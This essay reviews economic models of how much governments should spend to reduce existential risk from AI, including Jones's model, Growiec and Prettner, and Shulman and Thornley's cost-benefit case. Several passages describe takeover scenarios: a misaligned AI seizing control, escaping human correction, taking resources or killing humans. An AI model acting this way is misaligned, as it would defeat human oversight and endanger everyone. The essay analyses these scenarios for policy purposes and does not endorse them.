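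Jones gives little weight to this comparison and accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the precautions removed.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, had asked a more useful question: how much would people have given up to avoid the deaths altogether? Their first approximation is:

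share of one year's consumption = extra chance of death × value of a year of life × years lost per victim

Early estimates put the extra chance of death at 0.81%. A year of life was valued at about six years of consumption, and the average victim would have lived another 14.5 years. Multiplying the three figures implies that avoiding the deaths was worth giving up 70.5% of a year's consumption. That is too high, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If θ, which measures how quickly that harm grows, is 2, the exact share is 0.705 ÷ 1.705, or 41%. With a lower death rate of 0.44%, it is 28%.

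The 28% is a share of consumption, though Jones's AI paper cites it as a share of GDP. Consumption makes up about two-thirds of US GDP, so the equivalent is about 19% of GDP for one year. Such estimates also vary widely. Hall and his co-authors valued the lives at stake at $6.1 trillion, while the economist Luigi Zingales had put them at $65 trillion by assuming more deaths and 50 lost years per victim.

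Extinction would kill the young as well as the old. The average American has about 40 years left to live, so a one-percentage-point risk of extinction means an expected loss of nearly three times as many years of life as the same risk of dying from Covid.

### Jones's model

In the model, AI may cause a single catastrophe at the end of a period of T years, with T set at 10. During that period, people divide their income between consumption, c, and safety, x. If they survive, they go back to consuming everything. They choose x to make this total as large as possible:

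u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the wellbeing they get from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, and βV is the discounted wellbeing of the rest of their lives. Jones rearranges the usual condition for an optimal budget into a product of three numbers:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The share of income spent on safety is s. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption, since the average American consumes $56,000 a year. For a quick estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is also about 1.8%.

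The full model replaces this fixed effectiveness with an exponential curve that has a floor:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀ and can never fall below δ₀ × (1 − φ), however much people spend. The main scenario assumes:

- a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything
- half of that risk removable, so φ = 0.5
- a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part
- a life is worth $10 million today
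- θ = 2, and a discount rate of about 1% a year
- future generations count for nothing

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the effectiveness assumption in one line: spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

### The published results

The table shows how the recommended share changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Scenario | Share of GDP each year | Part of the removable risk removed |
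|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 33% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 87% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
| Catastrophe possible after 5 years | 16.9% | 44% |
| Catastrophe possible after 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |
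| Some concern for future people | 29.5% | 87% |

The last row includes one future generation as large as the present population. Each life in that generation counts twice as much as the average life today, because newborns have their whole lives ahead of them, so the total value at stake triples.

The best share of GDP to spend on reducing existential risk rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The share rises at first because most money is better spent on consumption when risk reduction achieves little, and it falls later because a smaller sum is enough to remove nearly all the removable risk.

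Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The recommended share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the recommended share was zero in only 13% of runs.

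Zero is the best budget when even the first dollar does less good through safety than through consumption. Jones gives a simple test. Let ξ be the part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and W the value of removing all of it, in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if:

ξ × T × W < 1

In the main scenario, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is about 0.6, so their product is about 3 and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were ten times smaller, or if spending were five times less effective, the product would fall below 1.

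### A mismatch between years and decades

Following these recommendations would cost more than the losses it would prevent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. This programme removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so it costs about four times as much as the benefit.

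The error comes from using two different time periods. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but in effect counts only one year of the sacrifice, because he measures the value of life in single years of consumption.

Jones's test for zero spending contains the same error. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so this spending buys safety worth at most 0.3 years of GDP. Multiplying that value by ten makes this loss look like a threefold gain. His rougher suggestion of spending 5% of GDP a year avoids this problem because it spreads the willingness to pay over the whole twenty years.

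When the costs and benefits both cover the whole decade, the best budget is zero in the main scenario and in all other rows of the table except the last, where it drops from 29.5% to about 2.7%. In the main set of simulations, the best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of the runs, instead of a third. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

The published figure also breaks the 37% rule from information security, which says that the best budget for preventing a loss is at most about 37% of the expected loss. The rule applies to Jones's curve, and the total expected loss in the main scenario is about 1.2 years of GDP, so the best budget is at most about 0.45 years of GDP.

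The published shares would be correct if the risk were ten times larger. With consistent units, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. The two median risk estimates in the survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%, although its questions covered a much longer period than ten years. Jones's headline figure therefore holds for someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing extinction within a decade, but not for someone who accepts only the 1% risk in his main scenario, unless spending reduces the risk more cheaply than he assumes.

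### If reducing risk is cheap

Jones's assumption about effectiveness implies a very high price for reducing risk. Spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove 25 basis points of risk, at an average of about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The first basis point would be the cheapest, at about $840 billion. Donors' figures for the price of a basis point are mostly between tens of millions of dollars and $20 billion.

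Jones values a life at $10 million. He lowers this to $7.5 million because in ten years the average person will have about 30 years left instead of 40, and discounting lowers it to about $6.8 million. Removing one basis point of risk for 340 million Americans is then worth about $230 billion. Even the first basis point isn't worth buying, because it costs $840 billion.

The next table keeps the exponential curve and the 50 removable basis points but changes the starting price.

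| Price of the first basis point | Best total budget | Share of ten years' GDP | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $270 billion | 0.1% | 49.8 |
| $10 billion | $1.6 trillion | 0.5% | 48 |
| $100 billion | $4 trillion | 1.4% | 28 |
| $840 billion | nothing | 0% | 0 |

If the first basis point of risk reduction costs $1 billion, the country buys almost all the safety available for $270 billion, or $27 billion a year. The best share to spend reaches 1% of GDP only if the first basis point costs between about $30 billion and $150 billion, and it never goes much above 1.4%. The best share would be somewhat higher in Jones's model, which treats consumption as equal to GDP and so overstates the value of a life relative to GDP.

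Spending a large share of GDP is therefore justified only if risk reduction is expensive but still worth buying. A price as low as $1 billion per basis point doesn't by itself justify spending several percent of GDP. That would require a much larger risk, returns that diminish more slowly than on this curve, or a reason to count future generations.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, but said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". He was more confident that the right number was far above current spending, and the table supports this. Its cheapest row, $27 billion a year, is more than ten times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026. In his August slides, he called $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. With consistent units, $100 billion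 is the best annual budget if the first basis point costs about $5 billion.

### Models with even larger sacrifices

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what share of consumption humanity would give up every year, forever, to make a powerful AI completely safe. They consider two ways such an AI could cause extinction after taking over the world's main decisions. It may have harmful goals from the start and cause extinction immediately, or its goals may seem good at first but turn out to be wrong when people can no longer correct them, causing extinction 50 years later.

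If each danger has a 1% chance, humanity would give up at least 12% of consumption in every case calculated. With a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven economic growth of 30% a year, it would give up 25%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5%.

Growiec and Prettner link the 1% example to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But their calculation starts after the AI has taken over, when the combined chance of the two dangers is almost 2%. LeCun's much lower estimate also reflects his view that a takeover is very unlikely, so the 12% figure doesn't show what someone who shares his view should pay.

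These shares are larger than Jones's partly because the calculation includes everyone who will ever live, although it discounts later years. Rapid growth also makes survival more valuable and the sacrifice easier to bear. If the economy grows by 30% a year, people who permanently give up a quarter of their consumption are only about a year behind where they would otherwise be. With ordinary growth, the same sacrifice would set them back much further.

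All the figures so far use θ = 1. With a higher θ, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, humanity would give up almost everything. That result depends heavily on the level of consumption at which they assume life is no better than death. Their tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, life would remain worth living on just over $1 a year.

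This assumption makes extra consumption look almost worthless compared with survival. With θ = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption in their model, and with θ = 1.5 it is worth about 430. Hall and colleagues use six years, based on US government values. Jones avoids this by choosing his utility function so that a life is worth $10 million whatever θ is. The near-total sacrifice therefore comes mainly from an extreme value of life, and a high θ alone wouldn't produce it.

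Growiec and Prettner also calculate only willingness to pay. Their model doesn't specify how much spending reduces risk, so it can't show how much safety 12% of consumption would buy, or whether a hundredth of that would buy the same amount. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and they are probably right if the risk is close to the levels in their examples.

### Does a value for one life apply to everyone?

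The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that the $10 million figure, which comes from small risks to individuals, applies to extinction. She points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the separate deaths. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that economists' standard tools suit small changes and risks that can be priced, but work less well for unlikely events of enormous scale.

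Chevalier tests the assumption against US spending on asteroid defense. She generously estimates the total cost at $3 billion and guesses that this spending halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, ten times as high.

Her estimate includes asteroids big enough to destroy a city and treats one that lands in the United States as if it killed every American. If the estimate includes only asteroids that could end civilisation, the cost is about $1.2 million per life, still far below $7.5 million.

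Low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. NASA showed in 2022 that it could push an asteroid off course, and the next reduction in risk may cost much more than that test did. If so, a government that values each life at $7.5 million could reasonably have stopped spending after the test. Chevalier mentions this possibility, and also that the public may want protection but be unable to judge such small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

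People might also value humanity's survival at more than the sum of their own lives. Extinction would also kill their children and end anything they hoped to leave behind. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research which suggests that people should fear a risk to everyone at once more than an equal but independent risk to each person. Jones leaves this out, so his value of life is too low for anyone who cares about what happens after they die.

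### What would the money buy?

Jones assumes, without data, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that governments knew roughly what they were paying for during Covid, but it is unclear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. For comparison, he puts US spending on limiting climate change, a danger with clearer trends, at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

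Lashkari asks whether a planner who is unsure of the probabilities should prepare for the worst plausible case. This rule leads to more spending if the planner is unsure how large the risk is, but to no spending if the planner is unsure whether spending works, because the worst case is then that it achieves nothing. Jones avoids this problem by averaging over both kinds of doubt in his simulations, but the average depends on the ranges he picked.

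Most proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, so their cost includes the benefits of AI that would be delayed or lost. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that drastically slowing AI is the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligence, and that nobody will do it because AI is too valuable.

An earlier model by Jones suggests how much people could lose if AI were slowed. It assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. In his August 2025 slides, Jones reports that people with θ = 1 would accept a 33% risk for that growth, while people with a θ of 2 or 3 would accept 2% at most. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with θ = 3 would accept about 25%. Someone who expects such cures would therefore give up a great deal by slowing AI to make it safer.

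Gan (2026) replaces the single effectiveness number with a model in which an AI company uses its computing power to build a stock of safety knowledge. Early research protects people for longer, so the company should spend more heavily on safety at the start of the dangerous period. In growth models, safety spending usually rises over time.

In one of Gan's examples, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the company's services. That 11-percentage-point reduction is 44 times what Jones gets for an entire year of GDP. Neither figure is a measurement, and the difference between them shows how little economists know about what reducing the risk costs.

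Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Gan considers taking computing power for safety research from customers or from the research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the finished system. If the company can switch its research chips to serving customers once the system is finished, the delay does enough harm that the computing power should come from customers. If it can't, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share for safety before knowing how well the research works, as long as the safety work doesn't make AI more capable. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

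Some economists question the risk itself. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Gans argues that an AI would kill humans only if they threatened its existence, which they would have no reason to do while it was useful to them. But Growiec and Prettner point out that a misaligned AI might also take the energy and materials people need, even if it didn't fear them. Jones's model also includes human misuse, such as using AI to design a deadly virus, and Gans agrees that this danger deserves more attention.

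Jones's case requires only a small probability of harm, so these arguments would defeat it only if they showed that the risk is very low. How low depends on the cost of reducing the risk. With consistent units and the effectiveness he assumes, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. If the first basis point of risk reduction cost $1 billion, spending would still be worthwhile at a risk of 0.01%.

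### One country paying for everyone's safety

Jones's calculation is for a representative American, but preventing extinction protects people in every country. During Covid, a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier argues that no country could keep most of the benefits of AI safety for itself, so past spending on American lives may not show what the United States would pay to protect the whole world.

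The $230 billion per basis point counts only the benefit to Americans, who would receive all of it even if the rest of the world paid nothing. But every country would prefer that another pay. In asteroid defence, NASA and the European Space Agency do nearly all the work, and Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States.

AI may be a harder case, because countries can add to the danger as well as decline to help. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted its AI industry, poorer countries with more to gain from rapid growth might expand theirs. Part of the risk reduction Americans had paid for would disappear, and each basis point of reduction that remained would cost them more. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies. He told Gilson that each has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do, and suggested international agreements like those that control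 nuclear weapons.

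## What governments may ask citizens to pay

A government that adopted any of these budgets would have to collect the money from voters. In their chapter, Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, then an Oxford philosopher, think that relying on voters for the money rules out the best-known longtermist argument as a guide to public policy. They also think governments don't need that argument, because a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans already supports much higher spending.

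### The overshoot objection

Shulman and Thornley reject the argument that losing the vast number of people who may live in the future would be so bad that even a minute reduction in the risk of it justifies almost any sacrifice today. They call a policy built on this argument democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

A government with this policy would build underground colonies and pay scientists to leave risky fields, and it would want everything done quickly, which raises the price. It would raise taxes, especially on consumption. It would also regulate new technology very cautiously, so people might go without better consumer goods and cures for diseases, losses that would not appear in a budget.

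Ord disputed the objection when a draft of the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that someone can care equally about people of every era without demanding vast sacrifices, just as someone can care equally about people of every race and birthplace without demanding them. Morality may limit what a person has to give up for others, and may set a stricter limit on what a government can force people to give up. Ord added that some people dread extinction for reasons unrelated to the size of the future. They may feel that humanity is a partnership stretching back 10,000 generations, and that our generation must not be the one to break it.

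Thornley, who posts there as EJT, accepted in his reply that the objection applies only to the argument from the number of future lives, but said a government can't use the other arguments to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. This is a difficulty for Ord, because a limit on sacrifice caps the total budget without showing which projects to fund, and a sense of duty to past generations doesn't set a cap or show which projects to fund.

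They also disagreed about the word "unacceptable". Ord preferred "infeasible", because voters often admire leaders who act ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. He gave the example of a $10 million safety rule that saves a tenth of a life on average, which is wasteful but hardly undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and reserved "unacceptable" for policies that cost more than citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large sum. He didn't object to people campaigning for a policy that most voters now reject, but he did object to a government imposing it before voters change their minds.

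### A case for people alive now

A cost-benefit test checks whether citizens get enough safety for their taxes. The narrator of *[Saying an old thing in a new way]*, an American who cares only about death and taxes, is happy to pay 6 cents towards a $20 million road project that lowers their chance of dying on the road by at least five in a billion. Across 330 million people, the project saves about 1.65 lives for roughly $12 million each, close to the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million.

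Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war together give a risk of about 17% over the next hundred years, or 1.85% per decade if it is spread evenly. Since such an event would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

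They propose a package of measures for the United States, with these costs over a decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic work in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
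| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate but only about 3% of the cost. Private funders alone expected to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, and ten years at that rate would total nearly twice the sum in the table.

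To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. They then calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, it would prevent one in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours.
2. Each American's chance of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
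3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces that to $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting the benefits to future generations.

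Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too pessimistic. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, and they put the resulting ratio of benefit to cost at over 5, though the arithmetic gives about 8. If we value a life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate as well, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from raising the risk reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 points, a judgement they don't derive from evidence about individual measures.

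The case for the pandemic measures depends much less on that judgement. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, which is 94% of the package's total. The margin is small, but this calculation leaves out all the benefits of preventing something worse than Covid.

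The package is a worse deal for a donor than for the U.S. government. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide on average, at up to $80,000 each. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the price falls to at most $16,000. Either price would be a bargain for the government, but the best charities save lives for much less. One commenter on the draft observed that the chapter explains what governments should do but leaves open where individuals should give.

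### Measures that might fail on their own

Ord's main criticism of the calculation was that it tests the whole package at once. If the benefit is only 1.6 times the cost on average, some measures could easily cost more than they are worth. Suppose half of the $400 billion produces 90% of the benefit. On the cautious inputs, that half produces benefits worth $581 billion, while the other $200 billion produces only $65 billion, so the government should fund only the first half.

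Thornley called this an important point that a more detailed analysis should address. But he stressed how cautious the first calculation was. It rounds the cost up, delays the benefit, uses the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and ignores smaller disasters. He thought each measure would plausibly pass by itself on more reasonable inputs. In the example, the weaker half would then be worth $805 billion and pass comfortably. If it produced only 1% of the benefit, though, it would be worth about $80 billion and still fail. The chapter doesn't provide the separate estimates for each measure that would settle the matter.

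Ord also pointed out that smaller countries get much less from the same spending. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its officials valued a life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the main American figure. The package would therefore be worth about 1/25 as much to Britain, and even the ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8.

Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious inputs, but worthwhile for a coalition. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American analysts had found that cutting those chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and more so if other countries joined. Ord thought that such agreements were notoriously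 hard to reach, and that relying on them weakened the claim that an ordinary cost-benefit test is enough.

He also worried that officials would distrust a large spending decision that depended on a guess about how much the risk would fall. Another commenter suggested calculating the smallest reduction at which the package would break even. That is about 0.06 percentage points with the cautious values for a life and for discounting, and about 0.025 points with the preferred values. Officials would still have to judge whether the package achieved that much, but they wouldn't have to defend an exact figure for the reduction.

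A former British official thought a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 was too low to persuade a government, because governments often carry out good projects badly. The official looked for at least 3, considered 5 good, and cited an average of 8.3 for public health programmes. Thornley responded to this criticism and Ord's by writing a new paragraph with less cautious ratios.

### How much more a longtermist government would achieve

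Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, partly because both would start with many of the same projects. Work on AI safety and pandemics saves many living people per dollar and also protects the long-term future. The main difference at first would be spending on preventing nuclear war. Ord thinks nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects, so a longtermist government would probably move some of that money to AI and pandemics.

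The rest of the claim depends on returns falling steeply once both governments have funded the best projects. The three returns curves used earlier allow a rough test. Each starts with 1,000 basis points of risk and a price of $1 billion for removing the first. The cost-benefit government pays up to $161 billion per basis point, the figure implied by Shulman and Thornley's preferred inputs ($8.05 trillion for 50 basis points). The longtermist government spends $100 trillion, a year's world product.

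| Returns curve | Cost-benefit government spends | Basis points it removes | Basis points removed for $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $5.1 trillion | 994 | 1,000 |
| Power law | $11.7 trillion | 921 | 990 |
| Logarithmic | $1.6 trillion | 51 | 92 |

On the first two curves, the cost-benefit government achieves at least 93% as much for a small fraction of the money. On the logarithmic curve, which Todd considers the best guess for existential risk, it achieves only 55% as much.

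A longtermist might not be satisfied even with 93%. The two governments differ by 69 basis points on the power-law curve, and closing that gap would save almost 7 × 10^15 lives on average if the future holds 10^18. Someone who counts those lives equally can agree that most of the risk has gone and still regard the remaining gap as an enormous loss. The main argument against the longtermist government is then that voters would soon remove it from office.

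### What citizens would choose to pay for the future

Some projects do little for people alive today but could matter greatly to future generations. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, even if those survivors prevented human extinction.

Shulman and Thornley would fund such projects out of altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that people are worse off when a government ignores those commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should include the loss. The US Justice Department has done this before, defending rules on disabled access partly on the grounds that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would each pay only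 pennies for them. A court also rejected an Interior Department method of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges, and one commenter thought $1 billion could achieve a lot. But it would add little to the total budget. Spending 1% of U.S. GDP, or about $290 billion a year, would be justified only if the average American were willing to pay around $880 a year.

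A standard objection to counting altruism this way is that people who care about others also care about the costs those others bear. An analyst who counts only their concern for the benefits will therefore recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for refuges built today, so there is no matching cost to leave out. Unlike charitable giving, taxes can also guarantee that everyone contributes, and many citizens might be willing to pay only on that condition.

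More people might come to care about the long-term future. In one survey, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. It reached 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Participants did not have to give up any money, so their answers are weak evidence of how much tax they would pay.

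Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade citizens to care more, but not to lobby, even in private, for anything beyond what citizens would then pay for. They compare this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker can be trusted to pay on reaching town. Similarly, other citizens will work with longtermists only if they trust longtermists not to use political power to impose heavy sacrifices later. This restraint would also reduce the money the two sides waste lobbying against each other.

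Ord doubted that cost-benefit ratios would persuade voters or politicians, many of whom find them dull or repellent. Thornley answered that governments should use the test to decide which projects to fund, while advocates could argue for those projects in other ways, including by appealing to concern for future generations. They then agreed that they did not disagree much.

### How much the present owes the future

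People may have a duty to pay more than they would now vote for. Philosophers have long asked whether morality can require someone to give away nearly everything, usually by considering what a rich person owes to poor people far away. Andreas Mogensen argues that this focus misses much of the problem, because for a utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, duties to improve the far future seem to outweigh even duties to the poorest people alive today.

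The demand to reduce existential risk is harder to escape than the demand to end extreme poverty, because sharing the work doesn't help in the same way. If every rich person did a fair share to end extreme poverty, each would have to give up only a small part of their income, so the burden on one generous person is heavy largely because others do nothing. For existential risk, on the power-law curve with 10^18 future lives at stake, the planner took about 97% of world product every year for ten years, even with everyone contributing.

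Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, as long as it breaks no serious moral rule and any personal sacrifice is minor by comparison. At present levels of spending, this is a fairly modest demand. Whether it could require spending half the world economy depends on what "minor by comparison" means. If people must compare their losses with 10^18 lives, no loss will be large enough to excuse them. If everyone is entitled to keep a decent life whatever the stakes, there is a limit to what they must give up, and it doesn't rise with the estimate of future lives.

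Governments have a further reason for restraint because taxes are compulsory. A state that took half of people's incomes for the far future would take it from those who reject the argument as well as from those who would choose to give that much. Many of the people who reject it would be poor, and consumption taxes fall heavily on the poor. Every public programme has opponents, so this doesn't rule out compulsory spending, but it does make the most a person could admirably give a bad guide to how much the state may take.

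Doubt about which moral view is right can also limit the budget, but only under some methods of handling it. One method multiplies the value that each view puts on survival by the chance that the view is correct. Under this method, a view that puts a very high value on survival can determine the budget even if it is unlikely to be correct. Suppose the planner gives a 1% chance to a view on which V is $8 billion trillion. If we ignore what people lose as they get poorer, the power-law budget falls from $28,000 trillion to about $2,800 trillion, which is still 28 years of world product.

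Alternatively, the planner can divide resources among the views in proportion to how likely each is to be right. The planner would then spend $1 trillion a year according to a view with a 1% chance of being right, and $10 trillion according to one with a 10% chance, regardless of how many future lives the view counts. Total spending on existential risk would be somewhat higher, because some of the same work would also be funded under views on which only living people matter. This method avoids the extreme budgets, but it needs a defence because the planner ignores most of what a view implies about the size of the stakes, which its supporters consider decisive.

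### Recommended shares and past national efforts

Ord recommends spending a small share of world product on existential risk. *The Precipice* put actual spending at less than a thousandth of a percent. Ord suggested multiplying it by at least 100, so that humanity would spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and added that "perhaps a good longer-term target may be a full 1 percent".

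In the forum discussion, Ord compared his target of 1% of GDP with the $400 billion package, which he described as 2% of a year's U.S. GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years. That is about 0.14% of GDP a year, roughly a seventh of Ord's target. Thornley also thought 1% was a good target, and Jones recommends at least 1% for the United States. Their agreement is weaker evidence for 1% than it seems, because Ord didn't derive his figure from a returns curve and Jones is unsure of his.

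The critic Jim Holt charged in the *New York Times* that longtermists who recommend modest budgets may be sensible only because they don't follow their own principles. Ord acknowledged the charge but thought these longtermists could be consistent. Limits on sacrifice, moral uncertainty, respect for other people's views and political feasibility give a longtermist reasons to stop well short of the largest budgets. But none of these reasons leads to 1% in particular, and some would permit 5%.

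Democracies have spent shares like these before. The Apollo programme took about 0.4% of U.S. GDP in its most expensive year. American defence spending exceeded a third of GDP during the Second World War, reached about 14% during the Korean War, and was still about 9% in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. Voters can therefore tolerate spending several percent of GDP for decades.

During the Cold War, citizens paid for defense against an enemy they could see, and they expected the money to protect their own country first. Neither is true of much spending on existential risk. The Cold War figures also measure how much people will pay when they are afraid, not how much safety they get. Some of the money bought nuclear weapons, a danger that Shulman and Thornley now want governments to spend more to guard against.
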